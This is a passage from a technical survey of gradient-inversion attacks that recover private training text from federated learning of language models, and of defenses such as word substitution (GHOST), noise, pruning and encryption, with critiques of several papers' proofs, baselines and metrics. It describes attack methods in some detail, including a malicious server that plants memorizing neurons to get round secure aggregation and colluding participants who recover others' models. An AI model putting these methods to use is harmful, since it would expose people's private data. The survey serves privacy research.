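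$$\left(\frac{\text{PPL}\cdot c}{|V|}\right)^{n}$$

With a perplexity of 10, 70 candidates per position, BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and a 10-token sentence, the expected number of wrong sentences is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$, so only the original would remain. Even with 3,000 candidates per position, about one wrong sentence would remain.

The lists are not random, so the real number is higher. Some substitutes probably replace very many tokens, and the candidates for one substitute may be similar enough that several could fit the same sentence. An attacker would also need a search method to find the right combination. But the attacker has the model that the client used to match hidden states, and could rank candidate sentences by the same measure. The low scores in the paper therefore show that simple attacks do poorly, but they don't show that the substituted text hides the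 original.

### A bound in the wrong direction

Feng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for GHOST. Let $x$ be an original sentence, $\tilde x$ its substituted version, $L$ the loss and $\tilde\theta$ the parameters after fine-tuning on substituted text. They assume that a small number $\varepsilon$, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy, limits how far the parameters move when the model is fine-tuned on the original text and when it is fine-tuned on the substituted text. They assume that $\varepsilon$ also limits how much the pretrained model's loss and gradient differ between $x$ and $\tilde x$.

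Their first theorem states that the difference in loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so a model trained on substituted text should also do well on the original. Their second theorem is meant to show that the gradients stay different enough to defeat an attack:

$$\lVert \nabla L(x;\tilde\theta) - \nabla L(\tilde x;\tilde\theta)\rVert = O(1)$$

This notation means that the difference stays below some constant as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Two identical gradients also satisfy this upper bound, so the theorem would need a lower bound to show that the gradients differ.

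The paper's own assumptions point to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the parameters move, which is a standard smoothness condition. Comparing both gradients at $\tilde\theta$ with their values at the pretrained parameters $\theta$ gives

$$\lVert \nabla L(x;\tilde\theta) - \nabla L(\tilde x;\tilde\theta)\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon + \beta\varepsilon + \beta\varepsilon = (1+2\beta)\,\varepsilon$$

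The first $\varepsilon$ is the assumed limit on the gradient difference in the pretrained model, and the other two terms arise because the parameters move. The gradient difference therefore shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as the loss difference does.

Feng and colleagues also measured both differences on BERT after fine-tuning on 800 substituted film reviews. The average difference was 0.47 for the loss and 40.21 for the gradient, which they take as support for the theory. But the loss is a single number and the gradient has about 110 million entries, so the two can't be compared directly. Whether 40.21 is large depends on the length of the gradients. A loss difference of 0.47 isn't small, because a classifier that guesses between two classes has a loss of 0.69.

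Even a large gradient difference would not stop the attack, because the attacker receives only the gradient of the substituted sentence and recovers the substitutes from it. How well GHOST protects the text depends on how hard it is to undo the substitution, which neither theorem addresses.

### The noise and pruning baselines

The paper compares GHOST with noise of 0.05 and 99% pruning, settings it takes from the GRAB paper by Feng and colleagues and describes as the strongest with acceptable quality. But in the GHOST tests, this noise lowered the BERT models' average accuracy by 18 to 25 points, a loss few clients would accept. The comparison includes only one setting per defense, so we can't tell from it whether milder noise would offer a better tradeoff.

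Feng and colleagues measured neither recovery nor perplexity under noise for the generative models, because DAGER's code failed with an error when the gradients were noisy. Later tests in *TIGER* partly fill this gap. Noise that did little harm to Gemma's quality still left most of a single text recoverable, so noise seems a weak alternative to GHOST for single texts. It protected batches of eight texts much better, and could be the better choice for them if the loss in quality is really that small. Nobody has tested GHOST and noise on the same model in that setting.

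The pruning results for the generative models are hard to believe. On the emails, DAGER's ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 was 1.00 both without a defense and with 99% of the gradient set to zero. Across the four models and three datasets, pruning never changed a recovery score by more than 0.01. It also lowered perplexity in all twelve cases, by at most 4%, even though Feng and colleagues say they pruned entries at random.

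Random pruning at this level should break DAGER. Each column of an attention gradient in GPT-2 has 768 entries, and pruning would leave about eight, so the column would no longer be the weighted sum of token vectors that the attack needs. One possible explanation is that the code did not prune the layers DAGER reads, or that it removed whole columns and left the others intact. Either way, the results are weak evidence of how pruning 99% of individual entries would affect these models, and GHOST was not compared with a working competitor on these models.

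### Replacing fewer words, or replacing them elsewhere

Other researchers have replaced words to protect text, mostly when a user sends it to a remote model. *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (2024) tested several ways of altering text before sending it to a classifier. Fixed rules that map each token to another were easy to apply, but they hurt the classifier badly and a sophisticated attacker could reverse them. Choosing replacements by context worked better. GHOST also uses context, since it compares hidden states for the whole sentence, but its candidate list for each token is fixed, which gives an attacker a starting point.

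A client could also replace only the identifying words. *Recovering From Privacy-preserving Masking With Large Language Models* starts with text in which markers replace these words, and uses language models to suggest plausible substitutes. Models trained on this text performed about as well as models trained on the originals. The loss in performance is much smaller than GHOST's, probably because most of the text stays the same. But the unchanged text can leak through the gradient, and the context can identify a person even without a name, as the *LLM-Redactor* examples showed.

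*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) provides the best evidence that substitution-like defenses may be weaker than they look. It tested an attack on four defenses that alter the vectors representing a prompt before a user sends it to a cloud service. Against ObfusLM, a recent defense of this kind, the attack identified 73.5% of the tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. On generation tasks and tasks that need an answer for each token, the paper found that no defense resisted the attack without making the model useless.

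Huang and colleagues did not attack GHOST, which sends gradients of altered text instead of altered vectors. But GHOST also works by keeping the model's hidden states close to those of the original text, so it may face the same problem. Feng and colleagues have published their code, though no one else seems to have published a replication of GHOST's results or a stronger attack on it.

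## Can the gradient be hidden instead of distorted?

Noise, pruning and word replacement change the gradients, so they usually make the model worse. With cryptography, a client can instead send its exact update in a form the server can't read. The server needs only the sum of the updates, which it can compute without seeing any individual one.

### Adding numbers without seeing them

Suppose three hospitals have updates of 2, 5 and −1 for one parameter. In secure aggregation, each hospital adds a random mask to its number before sending it, and the masks add up to zero. With masks of 40, −65 and 25, the server receives 42, −60 and 24, which add up to the correct sum, 6, but don't reveal what any hospital contributed. Real systems draw the masks from a range so large that a masked number looks random. To choose the masks, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one adds and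 the other subtracts. If a hospital goes offline midway, some masks no longer cancel, and the remaining hospitals have to help the server remove them.

In homomorphic encryption, the clients encrypt their updates in a way that lets the server add them without decrypting them. The server returns the encrypted sum, which only the clients can decrypt. The table follows a comparison in *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for encrypted federated learning.

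| | Secure aggregation | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Server can read one client's update | No | No |
| Server can read the sum | Yes | No |
| Clients can read the sum | Yes | Yes |
| A client going offline causes problems | Yes | No |
| Extra work for clients | Medium | Large |

Neither method changes the sum, so the trained model has the same F1 and perplexity as the undefended baseline, apart from small rounding errors. The drawbacks are in computation, communication and trust. Jin and colleagues put the usual overhead of homomorphic encryption at about 15 times the computing and 15 times the traffic, and this overhead grows in proportion to model size. When they tried Nvidia's FLARE system on BERT, a small model by current standards, it ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte machine.

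Their default set-up also gives every client the same secret key. If one client passes the key to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's updates. Some schemes avoid this by requiring several clients to cooperate in each decryption.

### Encrypting only part of the gradient

To reduce the overhead, a client can encrypt only the entries that reveal the most and send the rest openly. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, compared four ways of ranking the entries:

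- the size of the gradient entry
- the size of the entry multiplied by the model weight it belongs to
- sensitivity, which measures how strongly the entry reacts to changes in the private input
- the size of the model weight alone

Each gradient came from a single text. The attacker knew the correct label and used only the unencrypted entries. Gu and colleagues attacked five texts per dataset with LAMP and ten with DAGER, and kept the best of at least five attempts on each. They counted text as protected if the average ROUGE-1 was 0.2 or lower. The table gives the smallest share of entries the client had to encrypt.

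| Attack, model and text | Gradient size | Gradient × weight | Sensitivity | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP, BERT, CoLA | 40% | 60% | not reached | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, CoLA | 10% | 50% | not reached | not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, SST-2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | not reached |
| DAGER, GPT-2, CoLA | 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DAGER, GPT-2, SST-2 | 1% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Ranking by gradient size worked best overall, and it uses values the client has already computed. Ranking by weight size was the best choice against DAGER but useless against LAMP, so a client that tested only one attack could easily choose badly. Encrypting all the attention layers, about 23% of GPT-2's entries, stopped DAGER completely, but LAMP still reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.71.

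These shares are probably too low to stop a determined attacker. Gu and colleagues did not test GRAB, a stronger attack than LAMP, and encrypting 40% of BERT's gradient still leaves about 66 million entries unencrypted. DAGER might work again if the attacker applied its test only to the rows and columns without encrypted entries, provided enough of them remain.

The positions of the encrypted entries can also leak information. If a client encrypts its largest entries, the server learns where the gradient is large. In a model with trainable embeddings and a separate output table, an encrypted entry in a word's row of the embedding gradient reveals that the word is in the text, just as a nonzero entry would.

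Clients also differ in which entries are large, and any position that one client encrypts stays encrypted in the sum. If ten clients each encrypt 10% of the entries at unrelated positions, about 65% of the sum is encrypted. Jin and colleagues avoid both problems by having the clients agree on one set of positions before training. But they choose the positions by sensitivity, which did poorly against LAMP and is slow to compute. Gu and colleagues needed about 57 minutes to compute even an approximate version for BERT, compared with a tenth of a second for the product of gradient and weight.

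Gu and colleagues did not measure how much encryption time their method saves. Jin and colleagues report up to 40 times less overhead for BERT than full encryption. Since overhead is proportional to the number of encrypted entries, encrypting 40% of the entries reduces it by at most a factor of 2.5, and encrypting 10% by at most a factor of 10. A 40-fold reduction therefore requires encrypting a much smaller share or using additional compression, and the protection measured at 40% doesn't apply to that setting.

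LoRA reduces the overhead of encryption because clients send far fewer numbers. In *SHE-LoRA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encrypt selected columns of the LoRA matrix that acts directly on the text's vectors. They report 94.9% less communication and 99.8% less encryption work than their baseline, and reconstruction scores of zero for batches of eight or more. Model quality was close to that of unprotected training, but it can differ because each client has to compress the combined update back into small matrices of its own size, which can discard part of the sum.

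### What another client can read in the sum

Secure aggregation hides each update by mixing it with others, much as a large batch hides a sentence, but attacks such as the one by Li and Li have weakened that protection. Every client also receives the sum of the updates. In the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, one client subtracts its own contribution from the sum and looks for the other clients' sentences in the rest. This doesn't require the server's cooperation, so hiding the updates from the server doesn't prevent it.

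The attack proposes candidate sentences and computes the gradient each would produce. It accepts a sentence only if several of its words match the sum at about the same scale. It then subtracts that sentence's gradient from the sum and searches again, which lets it find fainter sentences. In one test, four other clients each trained on 32 film-review texts of at most 16 tokens. The first pass found 51 of the 128 texts word for word, and seven more passes found another 49. Together the texts had 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the length of the model's vectors. At that size, DAGER's test no longer rules out any words.

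The metric is exact match, so only complete sentences count. Recovery fell to between 41% and 43% with 512 texts of 8 tokens, and approached zero with the largest sums. With 32 Enron texts, the attack recovered everything at lengths up to 48 tokens per text but much less at 96, where only two-thirds of the sentences it accepted were correct.

The attack works fully only if clients train all the weights of a model whose attention and feed-forward parts run side by side, such as Pythia or GPT-J. On GPT-2, which runs them one after the other, a reduced version of the attack recovered 38 of about 2,200 texts, less than 2%. Recovery fell to zero at every noise level tested and when the server used the Adam optimizer to apply the sum. Shrikanth and colleagues did not adapt the attack to noise or Adam, and they caution that the Adam result doesn't establish protection against an attack that accounts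 for the optimizer.

### Colluding neighbors in a network without a server

In decentralized training there is no server, and each participant averages its model with those of its direct neighbors. Secure aggregation can hide the individual models, but different participants see different sums. If two participants collude, and one receives the sum of A's and B's models while the other receives the sum of A's, B's and C's, they can subtract one sum from the other to recover C's model.

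Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, extend this to networks where the colluders don't know how much weight each neighbor gets in the average. If $X$ holds the honest participants' models, $W$ the hidden weights and $Y$ the sums that the colluders see after removing their own parts, then

$$Y = W X$$

The same few weights apply to every model parameter, and after scaling they are small whole numbers. Lattice reduction, which code-breakers use to find small whole-number solutions, can therefore produce a list of candidate weights. Once the attackers have the right weights, they can solve for $X$. The attack requires at least as many colluders as honest targets.

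The table covers random networks that Yu and colleagues had already identified as potentially solvable. Recall is the share of 100 trials in which the list contained all the true weights.

| Participants | Colluding | Recall | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 7 | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 8 | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 14 | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 16 | 97% | 328 |

The attackers still need to know something about the network to pick out the right ones from 1,497 candidates. In all these tests, more than half of the participants also have to collude, which is a strong assumption for a group of hospitals but more plausible in an open network where one person can run many machines.

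The text experiment is weak evidence about language models because Yu and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on vectors that represented whole tweets. They recovered the vectors exactly and used another model to turn them back into words. For four example tweets, ROUGE-L was between 0.28 and 1.00, and the errors came from turning the vectors into words. The attack recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known model. Noise that participants add to their own updates doesn't stop the attackers from finding the weights, but it makes the recovered models noisy. Noise added after aggregation prevented a full recovery.

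### A server that changes the model

Secure aggregation assumes that every client trains the same model. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroImprint, an attack in which the server plants a layer of memorizing neurons in an adapter next to the embeddings. The layer turns each text into a single number, and each neuron activates only for numbers in its own narrow range. If only one text activates a neuron, the neuron stores that text, and the server recovers it by dividing the weight change by the bias change, as in the UTR attack on adapters.

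To get past secure aggregation, the server sends this adapter only to the victim. The other clients receive a version whose neurons almost never activate, so they contribute nothing to that part of the sum. The masks still cancel, which leaves the server with only the victim's update.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack with 2,000 neurons and ten clients, each holding 800 texts. They report that it reconstructs 59% to 79% of the victim's texts, although their full results range from 53% to 80%. The number of neurons explains most of that rate. If the 2,000 ranges are equally likely, a text has a range to itself with probability $(1-1/2000)^{799} \approx 0.67$. An attacker can recover more texts by adding neurons, and 2,000 of them take up less than 3% of Llama 3.2's memory.

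The rate counts texts, not words, and is hard to compare with ROUGE. With plain gradient descent, the recovered texts were nearly identical to the originals. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the average similarity between the sentence embeddings of the recovered and original texts was between 0.52 and 0.93, so some recovered texts were only loosely related to the originals. The attack hardly affected F1, which was between 0.83 and 0.85 with and without it in three comparisons on news classification, so a client that monitors F1 would not notice the attack.

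A client could notice the adapter because it contains many identical rows. *TriShield* (Wei, 2026) proposes a defense that resets such rows before training. The defense also mixes gradients from public text into the optimizer's memory and removes any part of the update that lies outside the few directions public text would produce. Wei claims that no text was reconstructed and that accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points.

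The accuracy figures are projections. The only measured run trained GPT-2 on 15 sentences. Under attack, training accuracy was 53.3% without the defense and 46.7% with it, a difference of one sentence. The argument for "zero utility loss" holds only if everything useful in the gradient lies in those few directions. Wei's tests used about three directions, estimated from 32 public texts, and the update kept only about 12% of the gradient. Discarding the rest could cause a real loss of utility, and the experiment was too small to detect one.

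The baselines are doubtful too. Wei attributes an attack rate and an accuracy on SST-2 to Shi and colleagues, who did not use that dataset. The privacy tests planted eight neurons in LoRA matrices, though Shi and colleagues consider those matrices unsuitable for the memorizing layer. Resetting suspicious rows is still a sensible check, and Shi and colleagues recommend something similar. Clients could also compare fingerprints of the models they receive to detect a server that sends one of them a different adapter.

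### From lost accuracy to other costs

Secure aggregation and full encryption remove the trade-off between privacy and F1 or perplexity if the server only reads what it receives. No setting of noise or pruning removed it for single short texts.

The clients' privacy then depends on the size of the group and on one another's honesty. Current attacks recover little when there are many clients and long texts, but better attacks may recover more. A guarantee requires adding noise to the sum, which again lowers quality somewhat. Selective encryption also has an adjustable setting, the share of entries to encrypt, but raising it for more privacy increases computing time instead of lowering F1.

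## Why can results from different papers not be put in one table?

Most researchers test one or two defenses, on models and text they choose themselves. To compare noise, pruning, word replacement and encryption, a reader would have to copy figures from several papers into one table, and many of the differences in that table would come from the models and text rather than the defenses.

### Two scores for the same undefended model

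To test noise as a defense, Balunović and colleagues (LAMP) and Feng and colleagues (GRAB) both fine-tuned BERT on CoLA for two epochs and scored it with MCC. Without noise, the model scored 0.557 in LAMP and 0.77 in GRAB. With noise of 0.01, the scores were 0.364 and 0.51, respectively. In a single table, the GRAB model with noise of 0.005, which scored 0.60, would look better than the LAMP model without noise.

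Model size can't explain the gap between the undefended models, because both groups used the 12-layer base version of BERT. Clipping can't explain it either, because it is applied only when noise is added. Clipping could affect the noisy models, since only Feng and colleagues clipped the gradients before adding noise. If a gradient has a length of 5 and the client clips it to 1, noise of 0.01 is five times as large relative to the gradient as it would be without clipping. Clipping doesn't change a gradient that is already shorter than the limit.

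Frozen layers are a weak explanation for the difference in results. Balunović and colleagues expect their assumptions about frozen embeddings and missing bias terms to reduce accuracy slightly. But Feng and colleagues also froze the embeddings in their defense tests, and in Gupta and colleagues' tests, freezing them barely harmed the pretrained GPT-2. The LAMP models may not have had frozen embeddings, since Feng and colleagues, who worked with LAMP's published code, list its embeddings as trainable.

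The remaining possible explanations are the training details and the test sentences. Feng and colleagues trained on all 8,551 sentences of CoLA's training set. Neither paper gives the learning rate or batch size behind the MCC scores, or identifies the sentences used for scoring. The 0.77 is higher than even the linguistics students' majority vote, and a model could easily reach it if scored on its training sentences. This is only a guess, which the published details don't confirm or rule out.

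Dividing each score by its own baseline helps somewhat. The table gives the share of the undefended MCC that remained.

| Defense | LAMP tests | GRAB tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.001 | 99% | 96% |
| Noise of 0.002 | 94% | 88% |
| Noise of 0.005 | 83% | 78% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 65% | 66% |
| 75% pruning | 100% | 94% |
| 90% pruning | 96% | 87% |
| 95% pruning | 92% | 79% |
| 99% pruning | 67% | 58% |

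The two groups' results agree at a noise level of 0.01, but this looks like a coincidence. At 0.002 the GRAB model lost twice as large a share of its MCC as the LAMP model, and at 95% pruning it lost almost three times as large a share.

Even the word "pruning" can refer to two different defenses. Zhu and colleagues proposed removing the smallest gradient entries, while Feng and colleagues (2026) removed entries at random, citing LAMP for the method. Keeping the largest 1% of entries preserves much more of the update than keeping a random 1%.

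### The same attack with different scores

Recovery scores vary just as much. With one CoLA sentence per gradient on BERT-base, LAMP's ROUGE-1 was 89.6 in its developers' tests, 83.9 in the *FedSpy-LLM* comparison, and 75.9 when Feng and colleagues ran it in 2024 with frozen embeddings and dropout on.

Part of the variation comes from how carefully researchers tune an attack they didn't develop. Feng and colleagues first ran LAMP on BERT-large with its ordinary settings and got a ROUGE-1 of 17.3. The score rose to 76.4 when they used a version of the settings that Balunović and colleagues had recommended for that model. Someone who stopped after the first run would have concluded that BERT-large leaks very little.

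Dropout and frozen embeddings can also change a score in an unexpected direction. With 32 CoLA sentences per gradient, GRAB scored 31.9 on ROUGE-1 with trainable embeddings and no dropout, which should be the easier set-up for an attacker, but 54.9 with frozen embeddings and dropout. Feng and colleagues don't explain this difference.

Results also depend on when in training the attack takes place. Most researchers attack a model that has just come out of pretraining. Balunović and colleagues also attacked BERT after two epochs of fine-tuning on CoLA. The ROUGE-1 score fell from 87.5 to 40.3 for the version of LAMP that compares gradients by their differences, but only from 89.6 to 85.8 for the cosine version. A defense tested late in training with the difference version would therefore appear to provide protection that came from the fine-tuning.

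### Length, batch size and language

Text length affects reconstruction scores. On CoLA, where sentences have five to nine words, the cosine version of LAMP scored 89.6 on ROUGE-1 and 51.9 on ROUGE-2. On the longer sentences of Rotten Tomatoes, with the same model and one sentence per gradient, it scored 64.7 and 16.3. Li and Li used film reviews of up to 512 tokens, so their results are not directly comparable with either.

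Batch sizes are also hard to compare because texts differ in length. Sixteen CoLA sentences have about 110 words in total, while sixteen of the longest reviews have 8,192 tokens. The total number of tokens would be a better measure, especially for attacks with a token limit, like DAGER.

The token count also depends on the language. As batch size grew in Li and Li's attack, recovery fell faster for French and Italian text than for English, German and Chinese, probably because the tokenizers cut French and Italian words into more pieces. A French hospital and an English one could therefore leak different amounts with the same model and batch size.

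### Matching, scoring and counting

LAMP's code pairs recovered sentences with originals by position, and the GRAB tests use the best match. *TIGER* uses a third method, which assigns each recovered text to a different original so that the total ROUGE-1 is as high as possible. The three methods agree when each gradient comes from a single text, but can differ a lot for large batches.

Some papers compute ROUGE on tokens instead of words, which gives credit for matching parts of words. Suppose the original is "Anna takes lithium", the attack returns "Anna takes lithography", and the tokenizer splits the last words into "lith" + "ium" and "lith" + "ography". ROUGE-1 is 0.67 on words and 0.75 on tokens, although the attacker has learned nothing more.

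A mislabeled metric can distort a comparison more than either choice. Li and Li report a ROUGE-L of 10.6 for LAMP on GPT-J with batches of four CoLA sentences, but this may be a ROUGE-2 score, as their ROUGE-L figures for long reviews probably are. Balunović and colleagues measured ROUGE-L scores of 48.0 and 55.2 with their two versions of LAMP on BERT, and ROUGE-2 scores of 14.5 and 21.8. Compared with the ROUGE-L scores, 10.6 suggests that LAMP is much less effective on the newer GPT-J, but it is much closer to the ROUGE-2 scores.

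The number of attacked sentences limits how precisely any two scores can be compared. Balunović and colleagues attacked ten different sets of 100 CoLA sentences. With the cosine version of their attack, the standard deviation between sets was 2.6 points for ROUGE-1 and 5.5 for ROUGE-2. Feng and colleagues attacked 64 sentences, which would raise these figures to about 3.3 and 6.9. Two papers that each attacked 64 sentences could therefore differ by 9 points on ROUGE-1, or 19 on ROUGE-2, just because they chose different sentences. The error bars in the GRAB paper don't include this variation, because they come from three runs on the same sentences. *TIGER* used only ten batches per experiment, so its scores for a single short text per gradient are probably even less precise.

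### One client standing in for many

Most of these experiments have one client and one server. Feng and colleagues justify this by arguing that several clients with small batches are equivalent to one client with a large batch. They tested this argument by attacking one of five clients. GRAB's ROUGE-1 was 2 to 9 points higher than with a single client at every batch size, which they consider consistent.

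Testing with one client seems reasonable for measuring recovery, as long as the server sees each client's update separately. But it can distort the measured effect of noise on utility. Suppose ten clients each add noise of 0.01 to their own gradients, and the server averages them. The noise in the average is $0.01/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.003$. In the LAMP tests, MCC was 0.526 with noise of 0.002, 0.464 with 0.005 and 0.364 with 0.01. A test with one client would therefore overstate the harm to the shared model, although each client's own update would leak as much as in that test.

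The argument for equivalence also depends on clients sending a gradient after every step and holding similar text. If one hospital writes radiology reports and another writes discharge letters, their updates move the model's weights in different directions, and a single client with mixed data can't reproduce this.

### Attacks that run on only some models

Researchers often can't run the attack they want because its published code supports only certain models. Feng and colleagues list what each attack supports in an appendix to the GHOST paper.

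| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa and DeBERTa | Text generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | Yes | No | No |
| TAG, LAMP | Yes | No | GPT-2, but only as a classifier |
| GRAB | Yes | Yes | No |
| DAGER | Base uncased model only | No | GPT-2, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, Llama-3.1-8b |

None of these attacks was available for eight of the twelve text generators in the GHOST tests. Feng and colleagues also left out the attack by Gupta and colleagues, because it returns many candidate sentences and they found its method of choosing among them unclear.

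The gaps also affect comparisons between models that have scores. A low recovery score for a BERT classifier usually comes from GRAB or LAMP, while one for Llama comes from DAGER. BERT-base-uncased is the only model that DAGER and the other four attacks can all run on without changing the other four's code, so only results on this model can be used to tell whether a difference comes from the attack or the model.

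Some of these limits come from the code and others from the method. LAMP uses a copy of GPT-2 trained with BERT's tokenizer to score fluency, so using it on another model requires finding or training a new fluency model. Li and Li adapted LAMP and GRAB to GPT-J for their comparison. The low scores they report could mean that GPT-J is hard to attack with these methods or that the adaptation had problems.

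### Who decides what is acceptable

When Feng and colleagues compared GHOST with older defenses in 2026, they used noise of 0.05 and 99% pruning, the highest defense levels with "acceptable utilities" according to their own GRAB paper. But the GRAB paper also describes a model trained with noise of 0.05 as "nearly dysfunctional". They tested no stronger noise because MCC had already fallen from 0.77 to 0.25.

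Whether a noise level is acceptable depends on the model and the task, so a level chosen on CoLA can't be carried over to other tasks. In the GHOST tests, noise of 0.05 lowered accuracy on film reviews by 3 points for BERT-large-cased and by 38 points for BERT-large-uncased. The uncased model lost only 5 points on tweets, but 47 on Yahoo questions.

The published accuracies cover four BERT models on three test sets, or 12 cases. The table shows the number of cases in which each defense keeps the loss of accuracy within a limit.

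| Largest acceptable loss | Noise of 0.05 | 99% pruning | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 points | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 15 points | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 points | 7 | 12 | 12 |

Feng and colleagues give slightly different GHOST scores in two places, which could lower the 4 to 3.

With a loss limit of 5 points, GHOST is ruled out in most cases. A client can meet the limit by adding less noise or pruning less, but GHOST has in effect only one setting. With a limit of 15 points, GHOST qualifies almost everywhere and has by far the lowest recovery scores. The choice of limit therefore largely decides whether GHOST wins, and in this comparison GHOST's developers chose it. A clinic that sorts urgent messages may refuse to lose 5 points, while a company that sorts customer feedback may accept a loss of 15.

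The rule also gives erratic results when researchers test only a few settings. In the LAMP tests, 99% pruning left an MCC of 0.371 and a ROUGE-1 of 24.7. With the same version of the attack, noise of 0.01 left an MCC of 0.364 and a ROUGE-1 of 27.7. If the minimum acceptable MCC is 0.36, both settings qualify, and the ROUGE-1 for pruning is 3 points lower. If the minimum is 0.37, noise of 0.01 no longer qualifies. Pruning must then be compared with the next weaker noise level tested, 0.005, which had a ROUGE-1 of 43.3, so the gap grows to almost 19 points.

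### What arithmetic can repair

Some differences are only in notation. Li and Li report ROUGE out of 100, while Feng and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. For classifiers, the GHOST paper plots one minus the recovery score, so a larger area means better protection. Loss can also be converted to perplexity.

Accuracy and F1 together give MCC if the share of positive examples is known. With noise of 0.05, BERT-base-uncased had an accuracy of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.61 on film reviews in the GHOST tests. If 107 of the 200 reviews were positive, its MCC was about 0.11, or 13% of the undefended score. On CoLA, the BERT model in the GRAB tests kept 32% of its MCC with the same noise. Both results are now shares of the undefended MCC, but they still come from different tasks. MCC can't be converted back to accuracy and F1, because many combinations of the two give the same MCC.

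When the learning rate is very small, an attack on several local training steps can be fairly compared with an attack on a single gradient by multiplying the batch size by the number of steps. Balunović and colleagues attacked a client that took four steps, each on one CoLA sentence, with a learning rate of 0.00005. ROUGE-1 was 66.5, compared with 66.2 for a single gradient on four sentences.

If researchers published the text their attack recovered next to the originals, anyone could correct for differences in scoring without running the attack again. They could recompute the scores with another way of pairing sentences, or check whether the attack recovered names and diagnoses.

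The remaining differences can only be removed by rerunning the experiments. No formula converts a score on BERT into a score on Gemma, or a result on nine-word sentences into one on long reviews. A rerun is also needed when an attack was poorly tuned, the training stages differ, or nobody tested the noise level being compared.

### Six set-ups side by side

The table covers four papers from 2025 and 2026, and the LAMP and GRAB papers, whose attacks and settings later researchers often reuse. The models listed are the ones the researchers attacked.

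| Paper | Models | Text | Texts per gradient | Recovery score | Utility score | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues, 2022 | BERT in three sizes | Sentences of 3 to 27 words | 1 to 4 | ROUGE, paired by position | MCC | Noise, pruning |
| Feng and colleagues, 2024 | BERT, RoBERTa | Mostly the same sentences | 1 to 128 | ROUGE, best match | MCC | Noise, pruning, dropout |
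| Gu and colleagues, 2025 | BERT, GPT-2 | Short sentences such as CoLA's | 1 | ROUGE-1 | Not needed, since the update stays exact | Selective encryption |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | BERT, GPT-2, Llama | Reviews, tweets, questions, emails, legal text, news | 1 | ROUGE, METEOR | Accuracy, F1, perplexity | GHOST, noise, pruning |
| Li and Li, 2026 | GPT-2, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B | CoLA, SST-2, reviews of up to 512 tokens | 1 to 128 | ROUGE | None in the main tests | Noise, in a side test |
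| *TIGER*, 2026 | Gemma-3-4B-it, EmbeddingGemma | Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens | 1 to 16 | ROUGE on tokens, one-to-one | Multiple-choice accuracy | Noise, rounding |

No two of the four recent papers report both recovery and utility for the same defense on the same model. The older work overlaps most, with both groups attacking BERT on the same three collections of sentences.

CoLA, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes are the closest thing to a shared benchmark for these attacks. Feng and colleagues even reused the random seed in LAMP's code when they drew their sentences for the GRAB tests. But these collections contain only short English sentences with two possible labels. They don't cover next-word training, and they contain no medical or legal records that clients would want to protect.

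Benchmarks for federated training also exist, including FedLLM-Bench for language models in general and FedLegal for legal text, but none of the six papers uses either in its tests. These benchmarks could at least give researchers a common set of clients and training data for comparing utility.

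## What would a fair comparison of defenses look like?

Rerunning every defense on the same model, with the same text and attack, might still not produce a single ranking. Each setting of a defense gives one score for leakage and one for utility, and plotting these pairs gives the defense's privacy-utility curve.

### Curves and matched settings

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both leakage and model quality and better on at least one of them. A defense dominates a rival if, for each of the rival's settings, it has a setting that dominates it. The client can then ignore the rival. If neither defense dominates the other, the choice depends on what the client needs.

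In a comparison at matched utility, the client first picks a minimum utility $u^*$. For each defense it then takes the lowest leakage among the settings $s$ that reach this minimum:

$$\text{leak}(u^*) = \min_s \{\,\text{leak}(s) : \text{utility}(s) \ge u^*\,\}$$

A comparison at matched leakage fixes the maximum leakage instead and looks for the best model. Both need several settings per defense.

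In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) measured such curves for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They tested pruning at six ratios. They also tested MixUp, which trains on blends of several photos, and InstaHide, which blends photos and then flips the signs of random pixels. They averaged accuracy over five training runs and attacked 50 photos. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so a higher score means less leakage.

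Without a defense, accuracy was 93.4%. Each of the three defenses had a setting that reached about 90%, so those settings can be compared at roughly equal utility. Each of the last three columns gives the average LPIPS, then the LPIPS of the photo that leaked most.

| Defense | Accuracy | 1 photo per gradient | 16 photos | 32 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.18 |
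| 95% pruning | 89.9% | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.43 |
| MixUp, 6 photos blended | 90.4% | 0.46 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.28 |
| InstaHide, 4 photos blended | 90.0% | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.56 |

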